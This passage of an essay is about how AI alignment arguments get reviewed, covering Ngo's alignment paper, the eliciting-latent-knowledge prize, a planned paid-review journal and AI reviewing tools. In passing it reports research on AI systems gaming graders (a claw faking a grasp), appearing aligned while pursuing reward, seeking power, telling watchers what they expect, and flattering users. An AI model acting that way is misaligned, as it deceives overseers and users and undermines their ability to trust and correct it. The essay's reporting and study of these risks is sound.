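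### Two forum arguments that became papers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He noted that discussion of the intelligence explosion had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities, and thought it a shame that academics had resisted the idea. He restated the argument in three premises:

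1. There will be AI as intelligent as people before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise makes an exception for anything that might prevent it, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers also said that the third premise requires more intelligent systems to be correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems.

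The argument gained critics, and the journal published 26 responses, which Chalmers answered in 2012. When David Thorstad later disputed the argument, he could attack the definite premises in Chalmers's version. That version lost some of the alarm, though. "Before long" meant within centuries, and much of the paper is about whether a person could survive having their mind copied onto a computer, which interests philosophers more than it helps anyone assess the danger. Chalmers was also famous by then and had a secure job, so he risked little by writing about a disreputable subject.

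*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) did the same for machine-learning researchers. Ngo wrote on a forum that he was translating earlier arguments into the terms of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and he borrowed the framing from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He describes training a single large network and asks which goals the training would strengthen, rather than what an ideally rational machine would do.

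At first the network learns a mixture of goals. These may include being honest, producing answers that *look* right to the people grading it, and acquiring things that help with many tasks, such as money. Graders make mistakes. In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Whenever graders make such a mistake, a system that aims at reward gets more of it than an honest system does, so training favours aiming at reward. Once the system understands how its training works, it can behave well because good behaviour is rewarded, and the people in charge can't easily distinguish this from honesty. Finally, people use it for tasks they can't supervise, where its goals may lead it to seek power.

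*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) appeared in revised form at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. (Chan is the Lawrence Chan who regretted never writing up Hadfield-Menell's explanation.) The forum version said that without substantial action, advanced systems "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for people. The conference abstract is about "hypothetical" systems that "could" learn such goals. It ends by warning that these systems might appear aligned when they aren't. The abstract of a later preprint adds that people might irreversibly lose control of the world.

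Machine-learning researchers got an account in their own vocabulary, accepted by their own conference, but without Ngo's opinion of how likely the problem is, since "could" is compatible with both 1% and 90%. That seems a fair exchange, because readers can check a mechanism but not a hunch. The forum post is the better source for how worried Ngo was.

The paper took about 21 months to get from the forum to the conference. Readers didn't have to wait nearly that long for the argument, because the preprint had been public since 2022. It was one of the papers Cowen had dismissed in April 2023, and it still lacked the formal model he wanted when ICLR accepted it.

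Writers can also translate a problem instead of an argument. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked whether a human judge can pick the honest side in a debate between two AI systems. They proposed running such debates with people in place of the AI systems. A psychologist could start on that without first accepting any claim about superintelligence. The title of *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (Lau, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also describes the aim of the earlier paper.

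### Prizes and commissioned reviews

Someone other than the author or the reader can also pay. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. Suppose one guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera. The system may know about the swap. But if people train it by rewarding answers that seem right to them, it may learn to say whatever someone watching the camera would believe.

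Entrants proposed training methods, and the center's staff looked for a counterexample, a conceivable way the method could still produce a system that tells people what they expect to hear. Judging was quick because nobody had to run an experiment. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. It also grouped the main ideas and published counterexamples for each group, which answered many entrants at once.

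About 16% of the proposals won a prize, and 28% won something. Those rates are far above the 1% assumed for the researcher's inbox, but they aren't directly comparable to it. The center had published a long technical report that explained the problem and the ideas that had already failed, so entrants knew what to work on. A prize also required only that an idea be promising, and nobody won $50,000. The contest is good evidence that outsiders do much better when experts first say exactly what they need.

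Funders have a more direct reason to buy reviews, since they have to decide whom to pay. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and some outside academics to assess research by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and published anonymous reviews of three papers. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research.

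A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that a machine-learning researcher whom it considered outstanding had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Most of the advisers remained sceptical. A funder that makes many long-shot grants can reasonably give one excellent reviewer's enthusiasm more weight than the average opinion, but a researcher deciding how to spend her only free week probably can't.

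Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, forecasters and alignment researchers to review Carlsmith's report, and published their reviews in 2021. The reviewers' estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). A journal editor would have had to reduce these reviews to a single decision to accept or reject. Publishing them in full let readers see which of the six steps each reviewer doubted, and Carlsmith's simple multiplication was most useful for this. The reviews didn't produce agreement, and Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022.

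The Unjournal pays specialists to evaluate research that is already online. It publishes their reports and ratings for anyone to read, but not the papers themselves. Its evaluations include one of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament. But it struggles to keep up with AI research. In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, was so inefficient that companies might be close to the limit of what it could do for them. He had inferred this from the slopes of company charts with the numbers removed from their axes, so the argument was well suited to checking by a paid specialist. According to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), nobody had independently audited Ord's figures six months later. By then several new studies had changed the evidence, and the team was asking whether an evaluation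 was still worth doing.

The Alignment Forum pays nobody and relies on authors to show that their research is good. According to Transformer, authors can earn membership by posting a lot of excellent alignment research on LessWrong. This adds little work for readers, because they were reading LessWrong anyway, but it rewards people for impressing existing members. A professor of natural language processing who could tell members of the forum that they were reinventing an old method would first have to spend months becoming known there.

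### A journal that pays its reviewers

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of a planned journal called *Alignment*. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), they say they want to publish mainly theoretical and conceptual work at first, such as theories of how agents behave, safety proofs and ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Such work needs closer checking than a blog post gets, but conferences often reject it because it doesn't improve benchmark scores. Editors will judge whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding, but not its effect on the world. The advisers include Irving, now chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Scott Aaronson, whose list of warning signs would be useful to the editors.

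The organisers regard reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One possible scale in the Alignment journal's plans has four parts:

- $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. A similar review of the stranger's 40 pages would earn $1,000. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

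Paying for reviews doesn't improve bad proposals, so somebody still has to screen them. If the journal paid $1,000 for one review of each of the researcher's 200 proposals, and reviewers were as good as she is at recognising useful ideas, each useful idea they found would cost about $143,000. If it paid only for reviews of the 21 or so proposals that pass her 5-minute check, the cost per useful idea would fall to about $19,000.

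The organisers tried a simpler version on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference. Reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent and $100 for a summary, which came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. This may mean that a journal should pay for replies as well as reports, though the conference deadline could also explain the prompt first reports.

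The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", may be the best idea in the plan. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs on what an accepted paper contributes, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewer or editors to change it. The organisers expected disputes at ODYSSEY and had very few. An expert who gets the summary with a 40-page paper can decide in two minutes whether to read the rest, and later readers benefit from the same review.

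The journal keeps reviews confidential unless it accepts the paper, so a rejected author can send the same manuscript to 40 professors, and none of them will know that two specialists have already found a mistake in it. Confidentiality makes reviewers more honest and spares authors embarrassment, but the journal could let rejected authors choose to publish their reviews. An expert could then ask any author who mentions a rejection to include the reviews.

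The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly so that anyone can volunteer to review them, though editors will still check that volunteers are qualified. This could attract specialists whom editors wouldn't have thought to ask and who would review out of curiosity, which is probably a better motive than $600.

Paying reviewers has its own problems. Editors might favour their friends, and reviewers might argue about whether their work was "excellent". Other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket donors' money. Many government employees can't accept payment, including most people at Irving's institute, so the journal would offer to give their fees to charity. Donors will fund the journal, and the organisers admit that the donors will have some influence as a result. AI safety already depends heavily on a few donors, so it would help if many reviewers came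 from outside the field.

The organisers say the project could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming one more place to compete for status. They promise to publish figures on its speed and the load on reviewers, and to continue only if the community finds it useful. When they published these plans, the journal had not yet opened, and they were still looking for founding editors and a part-time operations lead. They had neither paid the ODYSSEY reviewers nor asked them what they thought of the scheme.

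### Can an AI system do the first reading?

A model can read 40 pages in a few minutes for about a dollar, so it's tempting to have one read everything that comes in. In the largest test so far, AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. According to the Alignment journal's organisers, the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper.

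In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). The AI reviews also focused more on trivial faults and made more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint was that they judged novelty and importance badly. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something people would struggle to catch, 49% said it had missed something people would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

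These results are impressive, with some reservations. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers and committee members did, which is unsurprising because the AI couldn't recommend rejecting anyone's paper. A better test used 120 papers into which a model had deliberately inserted errors. The conference's system, which checks different aspects of a paper in separate stages, caught 21 percentage points more of the errors than a single request to a model did. An expert who pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks whether it's any good is therefore using a weaker tool than the one AAAI tested.

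The papers were also written by people who knew how to write papers. A stranger's proposal may use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, and its main fault is often that the idea is unimportant. AI reviewers were worst at finding that kind of fault.

Two biases make this worse. Models tend to flatter the people who use them, which the author who felt "crushed and humiliated" came to fear. The expert can partly avoid this by starting a fresh conversation and not saying who wrote the work. But the author may have revised the proposal until a model praised it, in which case the expert learns very little from another model's praise. Some people surveyed at AAAI feared that authors would start writing for AI reviewers instead of for science.

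The other bias, toward model-written text, is harder to remove. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) that leading models preferred their own output to better human work and struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. If the same preference affects screening, a model will pass fluent but empty proposals written by models and reject clumsy human ones that contain good ideas. Epoch AI tested models on tasks drawn from its own work, not on unsolicited proposals, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in screening.

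Even a small bias toward fluent prose could matter. Suppose a model screens 2,000 proposals, passes 80% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, and takes none of the researcher's time. She then gains about 159 hours a year. If the bias raises the share of bad proposals that pass to 5%, she loses about 80 hours instead.

The journal's organisers have a sensible way round this: they ask the model for mistakes that a person can check. A useful report quotes a paragraph and explains what is wrong with it clearly enough for an editor to agree with confidence. At first only editors will see these reports. If they prove accurate, the journal may send a flawed submission straight back with the report, and the author can resubmit after confirming that they have considered it and fixed any real problems. This puts the first burden on authors, but it takes them minutes, compared with the 100 hours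 it takes to write a proper paper. The organisers recognise that this is fair only if the problems are nearly always real.

The researcher could start tomorrow by asking a model for the first step in the proposal that fails, then reading the passage it quotes and deciding for herself whether it's right. If it is, she can send the author that objection as her short answer, and checking a wrong one takes her only two minutes. If the model finds nothing, she shouldn't conclude that the proposal is good. She still has to judge whether the idea is new and whether it matters, or find someone else who can.

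Specialised reviewing services cost more. Refine, one of the best known, charges $30 to $50 per paper, so using it on 2,000 proposals would cost at least $60,000. If the organisers received many bad submissions, they would need a cheaper check first. They also found no independent, systematic comparison of these services with one another or with human reviewers. In a small comparison by The Unjournal, with about 33 to 45 pairs of evaluations, the best models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another, though the margins of error were wide. Agreement between human reviewers is also a low standard, as Thorstad and Soares demonstrated.

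Language models may be more useful for finding the right human reader. In a 2016 survey, 75% of journal editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. Software for finding reviewers often relies on who cites whom, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. A language model might detect the similarity, and an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. Matching papers with reviewers is the journal's first priority among its AI tools. Such a tool could have put newcomers to mechanistic interpretability in touch with the language researchers whose methods they were reinventing.

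Models can also improve what human reviewers write. At ICLR in 2025, a model checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested changes where a comment was vague, rude or already answered in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. An expert could run the same check on a ten-minute reply to a stranger. It would probably have flagged that Bentley's answer was about self-aware machines, which Kruel hadn't asked about.

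Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xu have proposed using a model as an arbitrator when an author and a reviewer are stuck. They argue that judging a dispute after hearing both sides is much easier than reviewing a paper from scratch, and the Alignment journal's organisers find this plausible for factual disputes. The evidence Allen-Zhu and Xu describe comes from a single rejected paper, so it's too early to rely on the method. But many disputes between strangers and experts are about something simple, such as whether the argument on page 7 assumes that rewarded systems become honest. If the author disputes the researcher's reading, they could give the page and both interpretations to a model that neither has been talking to, and the researcher could agree in advance to look again if its answer supports the author's reading.
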